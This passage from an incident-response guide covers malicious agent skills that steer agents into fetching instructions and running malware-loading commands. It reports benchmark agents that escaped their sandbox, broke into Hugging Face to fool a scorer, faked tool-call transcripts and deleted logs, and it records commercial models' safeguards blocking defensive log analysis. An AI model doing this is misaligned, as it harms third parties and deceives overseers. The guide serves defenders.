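Other people in the company probably wanted a landing page too, besides the employee in the worked case. Until the security team checks the other laptops, it can't know how many agents the altered page reached. The team can use the chain from u to e to choose its search terms.

### Turning one chain into search terms

An indicator is a searchable trace of an attack, such as a domain, a file hash or a command pattern. Every link in the chain has at least one. The team can search the records of all the company's agents for them, but attackers can change some indicators in seconds.

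| Indicator | Where the team searches | What a change costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's name | Skill folders, transcripts | Nothing |
| Hash of the skill, page or script | Skill folders, stored fetch results, endpoint records | One edited character |
| Publisher's account | Installation records | A new account with no reputation |
| Domain | Network logs, arguments of fetch calls | A new registration, plus an update to every skill that links to the old one |
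| Command pattern | Transcripts, endpoint records | Rewording the page |
| Order of skill load, fetch and command | Transcripts, event streams | A different method of attack |

Searching for a malicious skill by name is almost useless when the attacker publishes many copies under different names. In one campaign that the security firm Koi found on ClawHub, more than two dozen skills were named "auto-updater" followed by five random characters. Searching by hash is little better. Zenity Labs lists three hashes for successive versions of the malicious setup file in the Paperclip campaign, so a company that searched only for the first would have missed the other two. A server can also give each visitor a slightly different page, so the hashes differ. Matching hashes are still the best evidence that two laptops received the same text.

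The domain is a more reliable indicator, at least for people who already have the skill. Their copies contain the old address, and the attacker can't change it unless those users update. The file Hoppe examined links to two documentation pages on one domain, so the team should search for the domain rather than the exact address from c2. On 30 July, the Paperclip attacker moved one of the downloads to a new host name under the same domain, and a search for the old host name would have missed that too. The IP addresses behind a host name are weaker indicators. Zenity Labs saw four of them within six days and advises using them only together with the host name and the time.

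### Why the order of steps outlasts the names

On 17 May 2026, an account on ClawHub published two skills that posed as assistants for TradingView, a market-charting service. Unit 42 found that they delivered malware the same way as a February campaign. A block of "prerequisites" sent the agent to a text-sharing site, where a disguised command downloaded and started a program that steals data. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the skills and gave no verdict on the other. The server and the program were both new, so a company searching for February's server and file hashes would have found neither skill.

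The order of steps stayed the same because the attacker needs all of them. The submitted skill has to look harmless, so the harmful instructions are stored elsewhere. The agent then has to fetch them and run a command before they have any effect. In the worked case these steps are c1, c2 and c3. The team doesn't need any names to search for a skill load, a fetch from outside the company and a shell command that all follow from one user message.

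This search also needs little data. Even the sparse events that Claude Code exports by default show all three steps.

The search produces many false leads, because any legitimate skill for a new software kit causes the same steps. It can also miss attacks, because malware can start without the agent fetching a page of instructions. Zenity Labs found four ways the malware in the campaign could start, and only one relied on the agent following the skill's instructions. The other three started it when somebody installed a package, used it, or called an ordinary Paperclip function.

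### Five stages of exposure

A count of "affected agents" means little until the team says how far the attack got on each one.

1. **Installed:** the skill's files are on the machine.
2. **Loaded:** the agent has read the skill's instructions in a session.
3. **Fetched:** the agent has received the text of the linked page.
4. **Executed:** the script has started.
5. **Data sent:** the script has passed data to the attacker's server.

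Defenders need to respond even at the first stage. Microsoft (2026) compares installing a skill to installing privileged code. Zenity Labs advises defenders to treat a machine as compromised if the malware ran on it, and to investigate any other installation or use. If they can't rule out that the malware ran, they should replace the credentials it could have reached.

Records for the last two stages are easy to confuse. The Paperclip malware downloaded its program from one address and sent the stolen data to another on the same host, so a network log that keeps only host names would not distinguish the download from the data theft. Traces on the laptop can help with the fourth stage. One variant deleted its program after a minute but left a marker file, which stopped it from running twice in the same folder.

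### A fleet of 400 agents

Suppose the company in the worked case has 400 agents, one on each laptop, and keeps their records centrally. All the figures here are invented. On 18 June, the team searches them for the skill's hash, the domain and the script's hash.

Identifying other affected users first requires knowing when the page changed. The stored fetch results contain two versions of the text. The last genuine copy arrived on 11 June at 16:40 and the first altered one on 12 June at 09:15, so the page changed between those times.

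| Stage | Agents with the skill | Agents without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 46 | – |
| Loaded | 31 | – |
| Fetched the page, either version | 24 | 1 |
| Fetched the altered version | 14 | 1 |
| Executed the script | 11 | 1 |
| Data sent | 9 | 1 |

Fifteen employees installed the skill and never used it. Ten agents, including the one used by the colleague who built a landing page on 6 June, fetched the page only while it was genuine. Three agents received the altered page but installed the kit from the official registry. On two laptops the script started, but a firewall blocked its message.

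How many users count as affected depends on what the team has to do. It must remove the skill from 46 laptops, replace credentials on the 12 where the script ran, and tell 10 employees that their addresses reached a stranger. A manager who asks how many people the attack affected should hear all three numbers and what each one counts.

The fleet also provides evidence about the cause. Of the 14 agents that saw the altered page, 11 ran an unknown script, while none of the ten that saw only the genuine page did. If the version of the page had made no difference, the chance of all 11 being among those 14 would be about 1 in 7,000. However, the agents weren't randomly assigned to the two versions, so the team should check whether anything else, such as the model, changed around 12 June.

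The agent without the skill matters most for the rest of the search, because its transcript shows no skill load and the address it fetched must have come from somewhere else. The team searches the earlier context for the domain and finds it in a notes file in a shared project folder. Another employee's agent had written the file on 13 June, after using the skill, and had recorded the link as the official documentation. Three more agents have since read the notes but have not yet followed the link. If the team had searched only for the skill, it would have missed the notes file and closed the case while agents could still find the link there.

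Searching for the sequence would not have found this agent either, and it would have returned all 24 agents that loaded the skill and fetched the page, because each of them then ran some installation command. Red Canary, a security firm, suggests ranking all the company's skills by how often they appear and looking first at those on a single machine. That would suit an attack aimed at one person, but this skill, with 46 installations, would look like a popular tool.

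### What the published counts measure

AIR's figure of about 26,000 agents is for the last stage. According to The Hacker News, AIR counted the messages its script sent back. In principle that is a much better measure than installations, because each message means an agent completed the whole chain. But only AIR has the messages, and the published figure doesn't show how AIR counted a person who ran the skill twice or on two laptops.

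The skill's counter on skills.sh shows 27,500 installations. Together with AIR's figure, that would mean about 95% of the counted installations led to a message to AIR. This share is surprisingly high, because some people never use what they install and others must have used the skill only while the page was genuine. Outsiders can't tell whether the counter missed many installations, some users sent several messages, or AIR's figure is too high.

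The 1.7 million installs of the Paperclip family belong to the first stage. skills.sh's *Privacy* says that the site receives an event for each installation, with the skill's name, the agent's name, the approximate time and a fingerprint derived partly from the network address. The site uses the fingerprint only to remove repeats within an hour and then discards it, so someone who reinstalls a skill the next day is counted twice.

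The total also adds up the counters of separate skills. The installation tool's documentation, hosted by Mintlify, shows that one command can install several skills at once. On 11 July, the leading Paperclip skill showed 7,800 installs and all six together showed 46,600, so the six counters were almost equal. That would happen if people installed the whole set with one command, in which case the 46,600 would represent only about 7,800 installations of the set. By August some individual counters were near 300,000, roughly a sixth of the 1.7 million. Even 300,000 may overstate the number of people, since publishers can inflate such counters.

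The counter can also be too low, because the installation tool turns off its reporting on machines that build and test software automatically, and Zenity Labs lists such machines among the malware's targets. Most installations may not have led to theft. The first ones happened while the skills were still clean, and afterwards the malicious command was in a secondary document that the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many separate victims there were.

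OpenClaw's *Telemetry* says that ClawHub's counters record how many separate users installed a skill while logged in. Uninstalling the skill does not lower the number, so the counter can't show whether a clean-up is working.

### How researchers recognised campaigns

A company that finds one malicious skill would want to know whether it belongs to a larger group, because the company could then search for the group's other indicators too. Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi grouped them by method. Nearly all the documentation looked professional, and each skill required a "prerequisite" that was malware.

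Grouping the skills by server would have given a slightly different answer. Koi treats three other skills as a separate campaign because they used a fake login tool, yet their Mac command fetched its program from the same server as ClawHavoc's. A shared server is fairly strong evidence of a shared operator, but a shared method is weaker evidence because anyone can copy it. The May skills therefore show that ClawHavoc's delivery method was back in use, but the people behind them may have been different.

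A third way to group skills is by publisher account. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that VirusTotal traced more than 300 malicious skills to a single account. They posed as tools such as Yahoo Finance and Google Workspace, and the same disguises appear in Koi's list. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would be a mistake.

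Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at Snyk, another security company, analysed 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* and confirmed 76 as malicious. They counted each pair of author and skill name once, so a skill re-uploaded under a new name counted again. At least one party used a program to generate more than 40 skills on the same pattern. Koi counted more than four times as many malicious skills on ClawHub in the same month. The Snyk team worked from a stored copy of the marketplace and confirmed each case by hand, which may explain part of the gap.

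Zenity Labs connected its cases through the address that received the stolen data. Two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and skills imitating two unrelated products all sent data there. Other researchers reported the first package in under two hours and the second within one hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after they became malicious.

Larger collections make such links easier to find. VirusTotal analysed 35,878 submitted skills for the series that includes *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). The security company ESET looked at roughly 900,000 and flagged more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Each skill counts once in these totals, whether it has no users or thousands.

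### What removal from a registry leaves behind

GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, took down the Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them. This stopped new installations from those listings but did not remove the copies already on users' machines, which users have to delete by hand, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Zenity Labs adds that copied instructions may survive in other repositories and on sites that collect skills.

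ClawHub's moderators have the same limits. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, they can hide, quarantine or revoke a listing, which makes it unavailable to new users. These measures don't delete copies already installed on users' computers.

Deleting that folder may not be enough either. Unit 42 describes skills from the February campaigns that set up a scheduled job, which kept the connection to the attacker's server going after the user removed the skill. The Next Web reports a skill that told the agent to rewrite its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it. The team should also search the 46 laptops for scheduled jobs and changed instruction files.

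In the worked case, blocking the domain would protect more people than removing the listing, because every installed copy of the skill still sends agents there. The block has to stay in place after the attacker has gone, because if the registration lapses, somebody else could buy the domain and put new instructions on the page.

### Who can see that it happened again

The company, the marketplace and the model's provider each see part of the pattern.

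| Stage | The company | The marketplace | The model's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | Yes, on its own laptops | A partial count | Sometimes, if the agent sends a list of its skills |
| Loaded | Yes, in transcripts | No | Yes, in the text sent to the model |
| Fetched | Yes | No | Yes, if the page's text goes to the model |
| Executed | Yes | No | The command and its output |
| Data sent | Yes, in network logs | No | Rarely |

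A company sees every stage, but only for its own agents. It could find all ten of its employees whose addresses leaked and still not know how many other firms the attack affected.

A marketplace can have data on installations at many firms, but not on what happened afterwards. Since skills.sh discards its fingerprints, it has no list of people to warn. ClawHub ties installations to accounts and may record the version, so it could in principle warn users unless they weren't logged in or had turned reporting off. Neither site collects prompts, so their data can't show whether an agent followed the link.

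The model provider is in the best position to notice whether the same attack affected other users. Its models receive the fetched page and propose the command, so it could see agents from hundreds of unrelated customers read the same text and then ask to run the same script. It does not get the logs that companies export. For example, OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, notes that Claude Code sends none of them to Anthropic. The provider also cannot see agents that run on another provider's model.

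To check whether other users were affected, a provider would have to search its customers' private conversations, and some contracts forbid it to store them. A program could compare the hash of each tool result with the hashes of known malicious pages and show staff only the matches, but an attacker could evade this by changing one character of the page. Searching fetch calls for the malicious domain is harder to evade and exposes only the address that the agent visited.

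The same caution applies inside a company, where employment or data protection law may restrict who can read employees' transcripts. The team can search hashes, domains and the order of tool calls first, and open a session's text only when one of these matches. A second person should approve each opening, and the team should record it. The event streams are personal data too. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that each event from Claude Code includes the user's email address. The address also makes it easy to contact an employee whose agent turns up in a search.

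Privacy concerns also slow the sharing of indicators between companies. VirusTotal (2026) offers a plug-in for agents that automatically submits unknown programs for analysis, but never scripts, source code or plain text, which could contain a customer's secrets. The plug-in's strictest setting blocks only files whose exact hash VirusTotal has already flagged. In the worked case, the skill and the page are text and c3 downloaded a script, so other companies would not receive any of the three unless the team submitted them itself.

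## What can be established when records are missing, altered or too many to read?

The worked case has five events, but in July 2026 investigators had to reconstruct thousands after a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The records were scattered across several companies, and the intruder, an AI agent, had encrypted or falsified some of them. Nobody had hijacked the agent. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark named ExploitGym, and the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat. The case shows how investigators recover and join records at this scale, and how well their first conclusions hold up. It can't show how to tell which text caused a command, because there was no malicious skill or page to find.

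### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's own logs covered only its side of the intrusion. The agent worked from a machine at an outside cloud provider, and the company retrieved some of the agent's logs from there while trying to stop the attack. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators matched the recovered actions to shell commands and to answers submitted to the benchmark. They then correlated them with Hugging Face's logs from its API and from the machines that process datasets.

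The outside log shows what the agent tried, and the platform logs show what reached Hugging Face. An action that appears in both is well supported, but one that appears only in the outside log is less so, because the agent had full control of the outside machine.

Much of the text was unreadable at first because the agent had cut its programs and stolen data into pieces and encrypted them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agent had taken. The investigators found the rest after reproducing the agent's key. They decrypted most, but not all, of the encrypted material.

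The finished timeline runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, cleaning up |

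The daily figures add up to 17,613 actions, the total given in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack. The investigators grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging fewer than three actions each, and then grouped the clusters into nine phases. At two minutes per cluster, one analyst would need more than 200 hours to read them all.

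These are the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Nobody has published an estimate of how many it could not.

### How two investigations turned out to be one

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about activity on its own systems, but nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, the connection came a day later through shared identifiers. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also found the same storage account and the name of an internal OpenAI server. The server name is probably the strongest match, since an unrelated attacker could have found a leaked credential but would have had little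 reason to know that name.

Some of the evidence had been available for weeks, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had connected its records. On 27 June an OpenAI monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. According to noze, Hugging Face's security tools also produced warnings during the attack, but nobody combined them in time.

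### What later records changed

Hugging Face inferred from the agent's actions that it was trying to steal benchmark answers. The agent had submitted answers to a benchmark, and the only customer content it opened was five datasets that appeared to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

A month later, three outside researchers examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI, including their full reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and they had already worked out how to generate the correct answers. They held back because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would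 read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, a problem that stolen answers would not have solved.

Hugging Face was therefore right that the agent was trying to cheat on a test, but probably wrong about how. The earlier experiments showed that reasoning traces can leave out real motives or include false ones. In this case, though, the agents' messages to one another support the same conclusion as their reasoning traces, and the agents had to rely on those messages to coordinate.

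The reported number of intruders changed too. Hugging Face's summary describes one agent, while Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 700 that took part in the attack, out of about 1,200 that used a shared message board on OpenAI's server. Hugging Face could not see that board. It could tell from its own logs what had happened on its machines, but not how many separate runs of a model were responsible.

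Some claims about the damage are still hard to check. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its source code, but OpenAI describes agents modifying a private repository, opening a draft proposal for changes, and deleting the branch (a separate line of edits) without merging it. Both accounts could be true if the review looked only at what remained after the deletion. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the extent of the break-in, so the published account of the damage comes mainly from the two companies and the specialists they hired.

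### Estimating how much is missing

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, often because the agent's container had reset, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

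The way the transcripts were chosen also limited what could be learned from them. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't be used to work out how many agents read the messages and stayed out of the attack. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board for any purpose, which let the researchers calculate what share took part. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, more than 90% joined in.

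The company in the worked case could run the same check on its own records by drawing a sample of 100 agent-started shell processes from the endpoint software's records and looking for the matching tool calls in the transcripts. If three had no match, the share of missing calls would probably lie between 1% and 8%. The sample has to come from a source other than the transcripts, because calls missing from the transcripts can't appear in a sample drawn from them.

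### Files the agents left in public

The agents also stored tools and passed on stolen data through public websites, so outsiders could check parts of the account without help from either company. The security firm HiddenLayer found two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used this way. Its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) lists 544 objects, of which the firm retrieved 510. The page for its longer paper gives the total as 547.

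The uploads span eight hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July, about 8% of the campaign. For that period, the files are detailed enough to reconstruct parts of the operation command by command. They contain no trace of how the agents first got in, which fits the timing, since the first upload was at 17:01 and Wijk and colleagues date the first commands on Hugging Face's machines to around 16:00.

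HiddenLayer acknowledged that many of the files are encrypted, that they don't establish the intruder's motive, and that the files alone can't prove where they came from. The firm also noticed that the intruder repeated work, for example by building the same login procedure at least three times. It took this as a sign of a capable actor with little memory, and listed several copies of a model running in parallel as one possible reason. The transcripts later confirmed that there had been hundreds of agents, which probably explains much of the repetition.

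More evidence turned up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside researchers collected links that the agents had created with a link-shortening service. Each link held a fragment of a program and the address of the next link. By following the chains, the researchers reassembled more than 80,000 programs and messages. Some were encrypted, and the keys were in other chains, so the team needed a large part of the collection to read a single piece.

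Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its findings and duplicated what it already had. The company had not known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. Because the researchers had found the same material by another route, the match supports the company's reconstruction. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI Hugging Face attack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a public repository had also automatically captured some of the agents' programs.

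In the worked case, the team should therefore search public scanning services and archives for the script's hash and the page's domain before it gives up on a missing file. Anything it finds there may still be exposing the employee's data.

### Records that the agent can change

The agents in the Hugging Face case also worked on falsifying their own transcripts to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that runs tool calls, so the transcript recorded one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

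All the cases found were small experiments and easy to spot. A search for subtler ones found none, but a good fake would by design be hard to find. The steps an agent took to install a fake still appeared in its transcript, however, so an investigator who finds such a step should treat every later tool result in that transcript as doubtful.

Some agents also edited or deleted log files inside their containers. This did not help them, because OpenAI kept its transcripts elsewhere. In the worked case, the transcripts were on the machine where the agent ran.

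The team can compare the transcript with a log that the agent's software does not write, such as the endpoint software's list of processes. It has to check the transcript against the log to find false entries, and the log against the transcript to find missing ones.

| What the team finds | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A shell command in the transcript, no such process | The agent's settings blocked the call, or the endpoint software missed it | The transcript is false |
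| A process started by the agent, no such call | A script or tool started it as part of its work | Somebody removed the call |
| Both exist, but the commands differ | The agent's software wraps or rewrites commands | A different command ran |

A difference between the two is a reason to look further, but the team needs to know how the agent normally behaves to interpret it. In the worked case, only c3 should start a shell. Many agents load a skill or fetch a page within their own program, so the lack of a new process for c1 or c2 means little.

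The comparison also has to be done quickly if a product deletes its records early, as OpenClaw does with its runtime logs after a day. It is less reliable if the intruder gained administrator rights on the laptop, because the intruder could then have altered the endpoint software's records too.

### What a chain of hashes proves

A log is tamper-evident if a later change to it leaves a mismatch that anyone can check. The usual method is to store in each entry the hash of the entry before it, and to calculate the new entry's hash from its own content and that earlier hash together. If *m*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

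*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ).

For example, a toy version of *H* multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number of characters in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The entry lengths below are invented.

| Entry | Content | Characters | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Text of the skill | 412 | 0 | 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| c2 | Text of the altered page | 958 | 412 | 1,236 + 958 = 2,194 | 194 |
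| c3 | The shell command | 87 | 194 | 582 + 87 = 669 | 669 |

Suppose the script that c3 started replaces the page in the log with the genuine documentation, which has 903 characters. The hash of c2 becomes 139, but the entry for c3 still gives 194 as the previous hash, so the check fails at c3.

The script could then recalculate c3, whose hash would become 504, and the chain would be consistent again. The team would notice the change only if it had kept the old final hash, 669, somewhere the script could not reach. A company should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to another system. With the toy function, a replacement page of exactly 958 characters would leave every hash unchanged. For a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

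Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, links its commits in the same way. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent in the AISI incident replaced a branch's history after a bystander had warned that its code was malicious. The new history would pass Git's checks, so only someone who had kept a copy of the old history, or the identifier of its last commit, could prove that it had changed.

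A chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent had faked the result of c2, as the OpenAI agents did in their tests, the log would have contained the 903-character page from the start. All the hashes would be correct, and the chain would protect the false entry from correction as well as tampering.

A valid hash chain does not prove that the log is complete. If the software had never recorded c2, the entry for c3 would follow c1 directly, with the hash 323 (the last three digits of 1,236 + 87 = 1,323), and the chain would be valid. Removing c3 from the end would also leave a valid chain, though an outside copy of the final hash would reveal the removal. Gaps in the identifiers can reveal entries missing from the middle. In the worked case, the identifiers run from msg-0141 to call-0144, so the gap left by a missing call-0143 would be visible, unless whatever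 left it out also controlled the numbering.

A chain proves little if the agent writes its own entries, so the software around the model, or preferably a monitor outside the agent's container, should write them.

### AI as the reader of the logs

Some logs are too large for a team to read unaided. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of the usual days.

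Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, so it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

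Some of this work is easy to check. If a model proposes a key for an encrypted file, decrypting the file with it gives either a readable program or nonsense. A model's account of what the intruder wanted can't be checked this way, and Wijk and colleagues were much less comfortable with that part of their work. They spent about $400,000 worth of computing on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

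The researchers write that they could not have done the investigation in the available time without GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models being investigated. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Recorded text can also contain instructions aimed at the AI that analyses it.

An AI analyst can also invent links. When an attacker deletes a log entry, the provenance graph breaks into pieces, and a language model explaining the gap may fill it with a plausible event that never happened. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the model suggest missing steps but not confirm them.

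The model may describe a possible step, such as a shell opening a network connection, but it may not supply identifiers such as a process number or network address. An ordinary program rejects suggestions that break basic rules, such as a nonexistent port number, then searches the surviving logs for a record with matching identifiers at about the right time. If it finds one, the step counts as observed.

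If it finds none, the step stays in the graph as an inference and receives a cost:

cost = α*D* + γ*T*.

*D* measures how far the step departs from documented attack techniques, *T* measures how unusual its timing is compared with 15 million ordinary operations, and α and γ are weights. A path's total penalty may not exceed a limit, which grows somewhat with the path's length. Zhao and colleagues set the limit by deleting known links from harmless records and measuring the penalty for rebuilding them. When a path exceeds the limit, the search stops and reports that the evidence is insufficient.

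Suppose the endpoint software had lost its entry for the shell at c3. The model could suggest that a shell started the script, and the program would check this against the script's own record, which should still give the parent's process number. If that record were also missing, the graph would show the shell only as an inference, and the team could report it as one.

Across three public datasets and one of the researchers' own, HunterAgent reached an average F1 score of 86.1%. F1 combines the share of true links that a system finds with the share of its links that are true. The rate of chains with invented links, which Zhao and colleagues call path-level hallucination, fell from 61.5% to 6.4%. When they deleted 70% of the targeted logs, more than 84% of the links the system returned were still correct, but it found fewer of the true links, and 95.7% of the investigations stopped for lack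 of evidence. An investigator missing that many logs should expect similar results.

The method works only if at least one independent log survives. It checks a suggestion only against the logs, so a false entry with consistent identifiers would pass. Because it works on operating-system records, it could not connect the page with the command in the worked case.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 12 does not require hash chains,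 and for most systems it does not list what each entry must contain.

Under the 2024 Act, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company would need to check which date is in force for its own system. An agent that builds landing pages would not normally be high-risk, so the Act's logging rules would probably not have required the company in the worked case to keep any of the records the investigation depends on.
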